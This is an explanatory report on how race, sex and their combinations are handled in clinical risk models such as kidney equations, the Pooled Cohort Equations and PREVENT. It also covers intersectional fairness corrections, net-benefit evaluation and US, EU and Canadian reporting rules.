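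Studies disagree about how much accuracy is lost without race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* contrasts two analyses. One found only modest bias in an equation refitted without race, while the other found larger bias and poorer accuracy. Both analyses favoured measuring cystatin C, a blood protein. Race was not associated with the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C, so this test may remove much of the reason for using race.

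### A formula for each combination

The Pooled Cohort Equations, introduced in 2013 by two US heart associations, estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. They use separate formulas for Black women, white women, Black men and white men, so race and sex can interact with each other and with every other input, such as cholesterol and smoking. Doctors generally used the white formulas for people who were neither Black nor white.

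The drawback is that each formula is based only on data from its own group. According to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, the equations came from four studies with more than 24,000 participants, but these included only 2,641 Black women and 1,647 Black men, compared with 11,240 white women and 9,098 white men.

Entering data for hypothetical 40-year-olds into the equations shows what can go wrong. All have an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120 and no diabetes. The non-smokers have a total cholesterol of 213 and an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50. The smokers have much less healthy levels, 300 and 30.

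| Ten-year risk at age 40 | Non-smoker, ordinary cholesterol | Smoker, very high cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.7% | 14.9% |
| Black woman | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| White man | 1.1% | 14.9% |
| Black man | 2.8% | 6.2% |

Smoking and bad cholesterol multiply the white man's risk by 13 but only double the Black man's. Such a large difference is hard to explain medically and more likely comes from overfitting to a small sample. The results also affect treatment. Under the guideline in force until 2026, a 7.5% risk was the usual threshold for recommending a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The two white smokers would have passed it, but not the two Black smokers.

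A 2018 reanalysis by Yadlowsky and colleagues found that about a third of eligible Black adults had a risk estimate either below 70% or above 250% of the figure for a white person with otherwise identical risk factors. Their revised equations, which used newer data and different statistical methods, improved accuracy among the race and sex subgroups, according to *Comparative performance of pooled cohort equations and Framingham risk scores*.

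*Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* tested the original equations on about 1.4 million US veterans and found that they overestimated risk for Black and white patients of both sexes. The equations put 18.6% of white men and 13.6% of Black men above a threshold for statins when a model fitted to the veterans' own data put them below it. Among women, the equations placed 5.2% of Black patients and 3.9% of white patients in a higher risk category than that model did. The racial pattern therefore reversed between men and women, although these percentages also depend on how many people in each group were close to a threshold.

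More data would not necessarily fix everything. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* refitted models by race and sex, using the same risk factors to predict deaths in a national sample. The models were adequately calibrated for Black and white men but not for Black or white women.

### Leaving race out

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations are separate for women and men but do not use race. They add kidney function to the usual risk factors, so errors in the equation that estimates kidney function can carry over into the estimate of heart risk. An expanded version can include the Social Deprivation Index, a measure of disadvantage in the patient's area.

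*Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that PREVENT's developers used data on 3.2 million adults, 13% of them Black. That is more than 400,000 Black adults, compared with about 4,300 for the Pooled Cohort Equations. Part of PREVENT's advantage may therefore come from better data rather than from leaving out race.

PREVENT has done well in outside tests. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that it was better calibrated than the older equations in a nationally representative sample and ranked people's risk of death more accurately. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. PREVENT's equation for heart attacks and strokes outperformed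 the Pooled Cohort Equations overall and within racial and ethnic groups.

In March 2026, US guidelines adopted PREVENT for cholesterol decisions. In their *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026) recommend it for most adults aged 30 to 79 without heart disease. They strongly recommend a statin for people with a ten-year risk of 5% to 10% and consider one reasonable at 3% to 5%. They also consider a statin reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of at least 10%, even if their ten-year risk is low.

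Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, using national survey data on 24,199 people. The table shows how the share of each group who already take a statin or qualify for one has changed since the 2018 guideline.

| Group | Strong recommendations only | Including weaker recommendations |
|---|---|---|
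| All adults aged 30 to 79 | −1.6 points | +11.6 points |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Black adults lose the most eligibility for treatment under the strong recommendations and gain the least when the weaker ones are included. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because race was removed from the equations. They warn that it could widen gaps in treatment, because Black Americans die of heart disease more often than white Americans and are less likely to receive a statin that guidelines recommend. But if the old equations overestimated many Black patients' risk, some of those who no longer qualify did not need the drug.

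The study analysed race and sex separately, and there is little reason to expect their effects to add up, because the old equations had different formulas for Black men and Black women. If the effects did add up, the share covered by strong recommendations would have fallen by about 6.7 percentage points among Black men and 2.1 among Black women. To find out whether Black women are losing treatment they need, a health system has to count them directly and check PREVENT's calibration for them.

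Ancestry can still influence treatment under the new guideline. According to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026), "higher-risk ancestry" is among the factors doctors should consider for patients with a risk of 3% to 5%. This leaves more to individual doctors' judgement, which is harder to audit than a number in a formula. The guideline also suggests considering early menopause and pregnancy complications, which give more specific information about a woman's risk than her sex alone.

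### Better on average, worse for some

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows how a model can become less accurate for one group because its developers added information about that group. In the paper's simplest example, a model predicts illness in 101 people using only their age and sex.

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
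|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

Without age and sex, the best the model can do is predict that everyone is healthy, which is wrong for 50 people. With them, it adds points for being young and for being female. This correctly identifies the young men and older women as ill, but young women get both sets of points, so the model wrongly labels all of them ill. The number of errors falls by half, and every remaining error affects young women. The 2009 kidney equation similarly makes separate adjustments for race and sex, so it could have the same problem if race and sex interact.

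Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using group attributes. Each group's predictions should be at least as accurate as those it would get from a model without the attributes, and at least as accurate as those it would get by claiming to belong to another group. A developer can check both conditions by training one extra model and comparing error rates, although small groups make the comparison unreliable.

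They tested these conditions on six clinical datasets. In four of them, a standard regression with a separate term for each attribute gave at least one group significantly less accurate predictions than the conditions allow, using a 10% significance threshold, which is more lenient than usual. In a sleep apnoea dataset, adding age and sex reduced the overall error among the patients used to train the model from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In the study's main comparison, on patients held back for testing, adding the attributes made even the average slightly worse.

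One remedy is to train a separate model for each combined group, as the developers of the Pooled Cohort Equations did. Separate models raised AUROC for every group in the largest dataset (25,366 patients in six groups), but lowered one group's AUROC by 0.19 in the smallest (181 patients in four groups). The smallest dataset's test sample had only about 36 patients, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

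Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by race and sex. Adding race and sex as inputs reduced the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. For Black women it reduced the error by 3.5 points, yet the model was still wrong 55.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A separate model trained only on Black women cut their error by more than 30 points.

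That striking improvement probably rests on very few people. The test sample held a fifth of the patients. If Black women made up about the same share as in the MIMIC cohort described earlier, the sample included only about 18 of them, and a 30-point improvement would amount to five or six patients. The result justifies testing separate models on more data, but not relying on one in a hospital.

### The case for and against using race

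The main argument for using race is accuracy. If two groups have different risks at the same test results, a model without race will overestimate one group's risk and underestimate the other's. Such a model is not neutral, because its estimates will be closest to the truth for whichever group supplied most of the data. The 2021 kidney equation appears to have this kind of error. Patients may have better reason to care about a correct estimate than about whether a formula uses their race.

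Opponents reply that race is a poor measure of whatever causes the difference. The kidney equation required a yes or no answer to whether a patient was Black, so a patient with one Black parent could get either of two estimates 15.9% apart. Race may also stand in for poverty, diet or poor treatment by doctors, and its relationship to these differs between places. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that including race in a model can act as a "smoke screen", because it attributes differences in health to something nobody can change and draws attention away from the causes of those differences. They would include race only where there is evidence that it improves predictions.

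Sex is often a closer guide to biology than race is, but both are rough substitutes for things that doctors can sometimes measure, such as muscle mass. A direct measurement is usually better than either, provided patients can get the test. Replacing race with neighbourhood deprivation is less convincing, because a Black woman and a white man on the same street get the same deprivation score, even if doctors treat them very differently.

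An intersectional evaluation measures improvement separately for each combination of race and sex. In the acute kidney injury study, adding race and sex helped Black women and harmed Black men, so an average for Black patients could have hidden both effects. A developer can use these attributes only for the groups whose predictions they improve, but this requires enough data to identify those groups. The Pooled Cohort Equations had too few Black participants to support a reliable formula for Black men or Black women. For a group that small, a formula that uses data from other patients as well is usually safer than a separate one.

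## Does correcting a model for intersecting groups help the smallest ones?

Correcting a clinical model for intersectional groups can make it somewhat more accurate for large and medium-sized groups, but the best available study does not show that it helps the smallest ones. Each group's correction is based on the model's errors for patients in that group, so the smallest groups provide the least data. Some corrections also leave patients worse off than the original model did.

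*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) compared marginal correction, which considers race and gender separately, with intersectional correction, which considers each combination of the two. The researchers tried one method that adjusts the predictions of a finished model and another that changes how the model learns.

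### Adjusting a finished model

Multicalibration boosting, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues devised, tries to make predicted risks match observed rates within every group on a list. It sorts predictions into bands, such as 10% to 20%, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a group and a band, such as Black women with a predicted risk of 10% to 20%.
2. Compare their average predicted risk with the share of them who had the outcome.
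3. If the difference is larger than a tolerance, α, shift all the predictions in that group and band to remove it.
4. Move on to another group and band, and stop when no difference exceeds α.

Suppose the band contains 400 Black women whose average predicted risk is 15%, but 100 of them (25%) had the outcome. The program adds 10 percentage points to each of their predictions. This moves them into the next band, where they may worsen calibration for women or for Black patients as a whole, so the program has to check those groups again.

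Marginal correction follows the same steps with a shorter list of groups, so it can miss opposite errors for Black women and Black men.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving each adjustment as a rule in a list and applying the rules one at a time to new patients. The hospital therefore has to know each new patient's race and gender when it makes a prediction. A developer who had removed race from a formula would be putting it back in.

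In small groups, the third step can change predictions that were already right. Suppose a model correctly gives eight patients a 25% risk, and α is 1 percentage point. The program leaves the predictions alone only if exactly two of the eight have the outcome, which happens 31% of the time. Otherwise it changes them by at least 12.5 points.

Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum group size, γ, but the program then ignores every smaller group. They can also loosen the tolerance, α, but this leaves larger errors uncorrected. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* cites a proof that the number of patients required grows roughly with the cube of 1/α, so halving the tolerance requires about eight times as many patients.

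### Training for the worst-served group

The second method, fairness-oriented multiobjective optimization (FOMO), gives each patient's record a weight during training. Giving Asian men more weight, for example, makes mistakes about them count more, so the model fits them more closely. A simple formula sets the weights from patients' attributes, and the intersectional version adds terms for combinations of attributes.

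The program trains many models with different weights and scores each on how low its false-negative rate is in the group where that rate is highest, and on its balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's sensitivity and the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged. The program keeps the models that no other model beats on both scores, varies their weights to produce new ones, and repeats the process.

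This produces a set of models because, as *APFEx* (2025) explains, conflicting goals rarely have a single best solution. Somebody then has to choose one. Lett and colleagues used a formula that balanced the two goals automatically.

The choice of model matters a great deal to the hospital. In the adult data, the candidate models' balanced accuracy ranged from roughly 0.70 to 0.76. A model with a sensitivity of 84% and a balanced accuracy of 0.76 wrongly flags 32% of the patients who go home, while one with a sensitivity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 0.70 wrongly flags 54%. A formula cannot settle whether catching the extra cases is worth the extra false alarms, so clinicians and patients have to decide.

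### Emergency visits at two Boston hospitals

The study's models predicted early in an emergency visit whether the hospital would admit the patient, so that staff could start looking for a bed before a doctor formally decided. The adult data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019, and 29.5% of them ended in admission. The paediatric data covered 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019, and 16.3% of them ended in admission.

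For each hospital, the researchers randomly split the visits in half, trained the models on one half and tested them on the other, and repeated this 100 times. For the adult FOMO models, they trained on only a tenth of the visits to save computing time. For multicalibration, they set the tolerance at 1 percentage point and the minimum group size at 0.1% of the data.

| Average across intersectional groups | No correction | Marginal correction | Intersectional correction |
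|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: calibration error | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Adults: false-negative rate | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Children: calibration error | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

A calibration error of 0.083 means predicted and actual admission rates differed by 8.3 percentage points on average. In the paediatric data, intersectional correction also lowered the false-negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%.

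Intersectional correction did better in every row than marginal correction, which corrects for one attribute at a time. But marginal correction alone achieved half of the reduction in calibration error among adults and about four-fifths among children.

The corrections hardly affected how well the models ranked patients overall. In the adult data, AUROC stayed at 0.85 in every version except the one that corrected false negatives for intersecting groups, where it was 0.84. Lett and colleagues conclude that fairness improved without a loss of overall performance.

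That conclusion is reasonable for ranking patients but incomplete for false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold a hospital sets. Suppose the false-negative rate for all adults fell by the same 1.7 points as the group average. Out of 1,000 visits, 295 end in admission, so the model would catch five more admissions. If the hospital considers a missed admission as bad as four false alarms, the correction is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 20 false alarms per 1,000 visits, and an unchanged AUROC does not establish that.

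The most convincing improvements were in groups with thousands of visits. With intersectional rather than marginal correction, calibration error fell from 0.102 to 0.089 for Black women (27,486 visits), from 0.104 to 0.088 for Hispanic women (10,262 visits) and from 0.091 to 0.062 for Asian men (2,384 visits). The remaining error for Black women was still about nine times the tolerance. Each training half included nearly 14,000 of their visits, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain this.

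The outcome being predicted also limits what the correction can achieve. Beth Israel admitted white women after 36% of their visits but Black women after only 11%. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this gap. But if doctors sent home some Black women who needed a bed, those decisions count as correct in the records, and better calibration makes the model predict more of them. This is acceptable in a model that predicts how many beds the hospital will use, but it would be dangerous in one used to decide who needs a bed, for the same reason that predicting costs was a poor way to measure need.

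### American Indian and Alaska Native men

The smallest group in the adult data was American Indian or Alaska Native men, with 170 visits and 82 admissions. They made up 0.11% of visits, just above the minimum size for correction.

| | Marginal correction (95% interval) | Intersectional correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.119 (0.060 to 0.163) | 0.097 (0.033 to 0.159) |
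| False-negative rate | 21.8% (16.5% to 28.9%) | 20.6% (14.1% to 27.1%) |

Lett and colleagues report that both improvements are statistically significant (P < 0.001 for calibration and P = 0.02 for false negatives). But the intervals overlap almost entirely, and a reduction of 1.2 percentage points among 82 admissions amounts to one patient.

The calibration result is even harder to interpret because each test half included about 85 of these men's visits. If the predictions were spread evenly over ten bands, each band would contain eight or nine visits, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.1 by chance. The measured errors of 0.119 and 0.097 are close to that, so they are weak evidence of how well either version was calibrated.

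In the paediatric data, the false-negative rate for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys fell from 13.4% to 10.3%, again with a P value of 0.02. This group had 19 visits and 10 admissions, so each test half had about five admissions, and one more or one fewer missed admission would change the rate by about 20 percentage points. The average improvement was about a sixth of a missed admission per test.

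### What 100 splits can and cannot establish

These P values are low because the test behind them was narrower than readers may assume. Lett and colleagues treated each split as a separate trial and tested whether one version consistently beat the other, but every split reused the same visits. Each man's visit was in the test half about 50 times, and any two test halves shared about half their visits.

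Splitting the data 1,000 times would probably make the P values even smaller without adding any patients. The tests are good evidence that the improvement did not depend on one lucky split, but not that it would appear among the next 170 American Indian or Alaska Native men to arrive at the hospital, because the 170 in the data may be unusual. Yang and colleagues' very small P values for chest X-rays had the same weakness.

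The splits may also have made the models look better than they are. About 90,000 people made the 160,016 adult visits, and the researchers apparently split the data by visit rather than by person. A model could therefore have been trained on one of a patient's visits and tested on another.

A stronger test would freeze both versions of the model and compare them on patients who arrive later or at another hospital. For the smallest groups, this would require an impractical number of patients. If the two versions gave different results for 5% of American Indian or Alaska Native men, researchers would need about 2,700 admissions from this group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 1.2 points. At the rate in the Boston data, collecting them would take roughly 300 years.

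Lett and colleagues also varied the tolerance and the minimum group size, and their results show that a developer has few options. With loose settings, the program left small groups uncorrected. With very strict settings, it adjusted the predictions for every group, but the improvements did not fully carry over from the training half to the test half. Strict settings sometimes made calibration worse for intersectional groups.

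### When ordinary training does as well

Other research suggests that correction helps most when the original model is poorly calibrated. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On the five datasets made up of tables, a common format for health records, the worst-calibrated group did no better with these algorithms than with ordinary training of a simple neural network.

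The algorithms were more useful for large image and language models. They were also sensitive to their settings, and Hansen and colleagues often had to try many settings to avoid overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data). Two older methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, sometimes did nearly as well, though they adjust everyone's predictions with a single curve and do not use group membership.

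*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found more benefit from correction. Adjusting a finished model usually reduced the error further, except on one dataset where the uncorrected model already did well. The two studies are compatible because both found little to gain when the original model was good.

The uncorrected models in Boston had plenty of room for improvement. But Lett and colleagues compared them only with models corrected by group. A single correction curve for all patients might have achieved part of the gain without risking overfitting to 85 visits.

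### Twelve corrections, alone and combined

Developers can choose from many other corrections but have little guidance on which to use. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested 12 of them on seven types of model. Three corrections alter the training data, five alter the training itself, and four alter the finished model's predictions. One creates artificial patients to fill out small groups, and another sets a different threshold for each group.

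On synthetic datasets, each with a known source of bias, the corrections mostly worked as intended, and combinations did better on average than single methods. The researchers then tested the corrections on real records of 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, using the stroke prediction task described earlier. They measured the equalized odds difference, a gap between groups in sensitivity and false-positive rates that is zero when both rates are equal in all groups.

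| Stroke prediction | Single corrections | Combined corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that narrowed the gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in AUROC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

About three-quarters of the attempts failed to narrow the gap, and on average the corrections widened it. Combinations of methods widened it more than twice as much as single methods did. Souligne and colleagues conclude that corrections interact in ways that depend on the model and the data, so the effect of a combination is not the sum of the individual effects.

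These results may differ from the Boston results partly because this test was closer to real use. The researchers developed the models on patients from one set of US states and tested them on later patients from other states. Of the patients used for development, 9% were Black and 7% had a stroke, compared with 28% and 15% of the test patients. A correction that suits one population may be wrong for another with a different makeup.

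The type of model mattered more than most of the corrections. Before any correction, LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.826 and a gap of 0.360, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.824 and a gap of 0.063. The best combination of corrections for LightGBM reduced its gap to 0.346 and its AUROC to 0.781. Switching to the random forest would have reduced the gap far more and lowered the AUROC by only 0.002.

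The best result came from a random forest with two corrections, which reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.014. If Black patients in the test states had strokes at the average rate, there were only about 50 strokes among Black men and 50 among Black women, so a difference of 5 percentage points is two or three patients. The result is also probably partly due to luck, because the researchers picked this version out of many after seeing the results.

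A small gap may also mean that a model flags hardly anyone. The best random forest was right 90.8% of the time, about as often as a model that flagged nobody in the whole cohort would be. A hospital would need to see the forest's sensitivity in each group before using it.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

When a model does badly for a small group, the obvious remedy is to train it on more patients from that group, and the quickest way to get them is usually from another hospital. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and checked whether accuracy improved for the first hospital's Black, white and "other" patients. They did not combine race with any other attribute.

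The effect of adding data varied widely. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients in the "other" category. At a second hospital, accuracy improved overall and for white patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients and those in the "other" category. This happened even when the extra patients came from the same hospital.

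Tan and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which data would help. They tried choosing the hospitals with the highest share of patients from the group, the hospitals with the most such patients, and the hospitals whose patients most resembled those at the first hospital. None of these methods reliably improved the group's results.

Added data tended to help when it brought the share of a group that the model flagged closer to the share that had the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 30% of a group when only 10% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. A developer can only find out whether the two shares have moved closer by retraining the model and testing it on patients from the group, which again requires enough of them.

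Recalibrating the model after adding data did not protect the smaller groups. The table shows the average change in accuracy when the researchers added data from the least suitable hospital.

| Patients | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| White | −3.4 points | +1.2 points |
| Black | −4.1 points | −5.9 points |
| Other | −3.4 points | −13.0 points |

Tan and colleagues write that recalibration improved the worst results on average, but these figures show an improvement only for white patients. The recalibration used a single curve based on 200 patients, and in 11 of the 12 hospitals most patients were white, so the curve probably fitted white patients best.

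Small numbers also make some of these results unreliable. Each test used 400 patients, and at the hospital where the "other" group did worse, that group would have had only about 20. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions reduced accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent data included only 17 Black patients.

These findings concern training data, so they do not weaken the case for collecting more cases to audit a finished model.

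### Levelling down

A correction can also achieve equality by making a model worse for the groups it served well, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 sick patients in one group and 30 of 100 in another. A developer could close the gap by finding 20 more cases in the second group, but it is much easier to miss 20 more in the first, which harms 20 patients without helping anyone.

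Standard fairness methods do not rule out levelling down, because many of them penalize any difference between groups regardless of how the model removes it. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) found that such penalties made clinical models perform worse and introduced differences in calibration between groups. The randomized predictions that Pleiss and colleagues describe also level down, because the patients who get them are in the group that the model served better.

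Some egalitarians defend levelling down in other settings. If a school cannot offer a prize fairly, it may be right to offer it to nobody, because part of a prize's value comes from comparison with others. A diagnosis has no such comparative value. If a doctor misses a Black woman's cancer, also missing a white man's cancer harms him and does not help her.

Lett and colleagues designed their second method to avoid this problem by lowering the highest false-negative rate instead of the gap between groups. White women, the largest group, also had a lower false-negative rate with intersectional correction (15.3%) than with marginal correction (16.1%).

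However, lowering the false-negative rate can increase false alarms. The reweighted intensive-care model described earlier had the opposite problem, raising few false alarms but missing most deaths. A developer who tracks only one kind of error can therefore harm every group and still report an improvement.

### Measuring what patients gain

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. It counts the patients whom a model correctly sends for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it sends unnecessarily. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapted it for comparing groups:

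subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ / N) × (TP − FP × t / (1 − t))

N is the number of people in the group, and π is the share who would have the outcome without treatment. TP is the number of people the model correctly flags, and FP is the number of false alarms. λ is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody has the disease, and 0 if everyone has it and nobody gets treatment.

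The threshold t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and it determines how much a false alarm counts against a correct flag. If doctors are willing to treat people with a 15% risk, they accept 85 unnecessary treatments for every 15 useful ones. Each false alarm therefore cancels 15/85, or about 0.18, of the benefit of a correct flag.

Suppose that 600 people in a group of 10,000 will develop diabetes, and that a prevention programme stops 58% of cases. A model flags 1,000 people, 200 of them correctly. The 800 false alarms offset about 141 of the correct flags, leaving 59. Multiplying 59 by 0.58 gives a net gain equivalent to about 34 prevented cases per 10,000 people. With 1,200 false alarms instead of 800, the model would have done more harm than good, although its sensitivity would have been the same.

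Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, using a model that predicted diabetes within five years. The table gives each ethnic group's score per 10,000 people.

| Group | No programme | With a model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

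The model helped every group, Asian people most, which narrowed the gap between them and white people by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66). A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk, and their score was 32 points lower. This supports the argument that leaving out race or ethnicity can harm a minority, at least when the disease is much more common in that group.

The researchers also tested a policy that enrolled a random 5% of people, regardless of risk. It narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 25, about half as much as the model did, but left both groups worse off than having no programme. White people lost more because more of their places went to people who would not have developed diabetes. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have counted the policy as a success.

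Net benefit can also show how much the whole population loses when a disadvantaged group gets priority. In a second example, a model selected people for lung cancer scans. When there were enough scans for everyone above the usual threshold, the most deprived fifth of the population gained the most, and no group had to lose for another to benefit. When only 3% of people could have a scan, the hospital had to choose who would get one. Different thresholds for the most deprived group changed its net benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000, but changed the whole population's by no more than 0.8. Giving these patients priority would therefore have reduced the overall net benefit only slightly.

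The measure's assumptions may not hold equally for every group. Both examples used the same λ for everyone. If fewer Black women can attend a diabetes programme because of their working hours, the programme will prevent fewer cases among them, and the calculation will overstate their benefit. The formula allows a separate λ for each group, but few trials are large enough to estimate one for an intersectional group. The share who would have the outcome, π, comes from medical records, so undiagnosed illness makes a group look healthier than it is.

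Net benefit does not solve the problem of small numbers either. The two examples compared ethnic groups and levels of deprivation separately. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues write that sampling variability limits what anyone can learn about combinations of attributes, and they recommend focusing on combinations with known health inequalities.

Even so, net benefit is a better test of a correction than the size of a gap. A developer can calculate it for each group with and without the correction, using patients whose data were not used to develop either version, and reject any version that leaves a group clearly worse off. For a group like the American Indian and Alaska Native men in Boston, the result will usually be too uncertain to show whether the correction helps or harms them.

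Roller and colleagues argue that hospitals can still use a model that works less well for some groups, particularly where doctors have no other decision support. They would require a leaflet, like the one in a box of medicine, that lists how well the model performs in each group and which groups had too few patients in the training data. They add that these warnings must not become an excuse for leaving the model as it is. For the men in Boston, the leaflet would list a false-negative rate of about 21% and the number of admissions behind that figure, 82.

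## What do laws and reporting standards require, and how often is it done?

The main laws and reporting standards for clinical models in the United States and the European Union do not explicitly require anyone to test a model on combined groups such as Black women. US civil rights rules do prohibit discrimination on a combination of grounds, and one set of voluntary recommendations encourages developers to consider combined groups. The few available counts suggest that most researchers still look at one attribute at a time.

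### Recommendations for health datasets

The most detailed guidance comes from STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who build datasets and 11 for people who use them to develop or test medical AI. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, clinicians and regulators.

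Before testing a model, a developer who follows the recommendations identifies which groups might fare worse with it. A group can combine several attributes, such as age and gender. The developer then reports the model's performance for each group, with a measure of uncertainty, and checks other groups for problems. If the results for a group are poor or uncertain, the developer reports this as a risk and plans how to monitor and reduce it.

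This last step matters most for small groups, because it stops a developer from treating a lack of data as a pass. Choosing groups in advance also reduces false alarms.

But the recommendations do not require developers to evaluate combinations of groups. For the wider search, Alderman and colleagues write only that it "might be appropriate to consider evaluation in intersectional groups". A developer could check women and Black patients separately, justify that choice, and still comply.

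Following the privacy advice can also hide combined groups. When individual records might identify people, dataset builders are advised to publish summary figures instead, such as the share of patients in each category. If 12% of patients are Black and 50% are women, Black women could make up anywhere from 0% to 12% of the dataset. Intersectional research needs figures for combinations of categories as well.

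The project's glossary states that nobody can predict the combined effect of several disadvantages from their separate effects. That claim is too strong, because the MAIHDA studies described earlier found mostly additive patterns. A better reason to check combinations is that some groups do not fit the additive pattern, and researchers often do not know in advance which ones.

The recommendations are voluntary, though funders and regulators can require them. Alderman and colleagues do not recommend methods for making models fairer, because research on whether these work is still under way. They ask developers who use such methods to report what they did and why.

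### What researchers should report about a model

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers should report when they publish a clinical prediction model. Its 27-item checklist replaces a 2015 version. Researchers should describe known health inequalities, explain anything they did to make the model fairer, and report its performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups".

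None of the items mentions combined groups, and researchers decide which subgroups are "key". For the model in the first table of miss rates above, they could satisfy the item on subgroups by publishing only the equal rates for men, women, Black patients and white patients, which don't show the gaps between combined groups.

Researchers should also explain why they chose the outcome that the model predicts and state whether they assessed it consistently across sociodemographic groups. This item could be more useful because it would have required the developers of the cost-based algorithm to explain why they used cost to measure need, which might have exposed the problem before hospitals used the model.

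TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting. Researchers who did nothing about fairness can comply by saying so, and a company that never publishes a study of its model has no reason to use the checklist.

### Canada's intersectional framework

Canada's federal health bodies use a framework called Sex- and Gender-Based Analysis Plus (SGBA Plus). Ghanem, Moraleja and colleagues (2025) used it to organize their review of AI in public health, *Integrating health equity in artificial intelligence for public health in Canada*. The framework covers people's identities, group membership and social context, and "systems of oppression". Health Canada, which regulates medical devices, also asks makers of devices that use machine learning to consider SGBA Plus.

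SGBA Plus is closer to Bowleg's account of intersectionality than the other standards because it includes the systems behind people's identities. But it is a way of thinking about a problem rather than a statistical test, so one analyst could use it to justify measuring error rates in 30 combined groups and another to write a paragraph about inequality.

### The US rule on decision support tools

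Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), lists race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, "or any combination thereof", as prohibited grounds. A patient can therefore complain that a hospital discriminated against her as a Black woman, the kind of claim the trial court rejected in the General Motors case.

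Section 92.210 separately prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models, formulas such as the kidney equations, and paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the listed attributes as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

The regulation's general ban on discrimination covers combinations of attributes and applies to everything a hospital does in its health programmes. Section 92.210 lists the attributes without mentioning combinations, whereas the provision on health insurance does mention them. A lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate, but the argument is weak because the general ban still applies.

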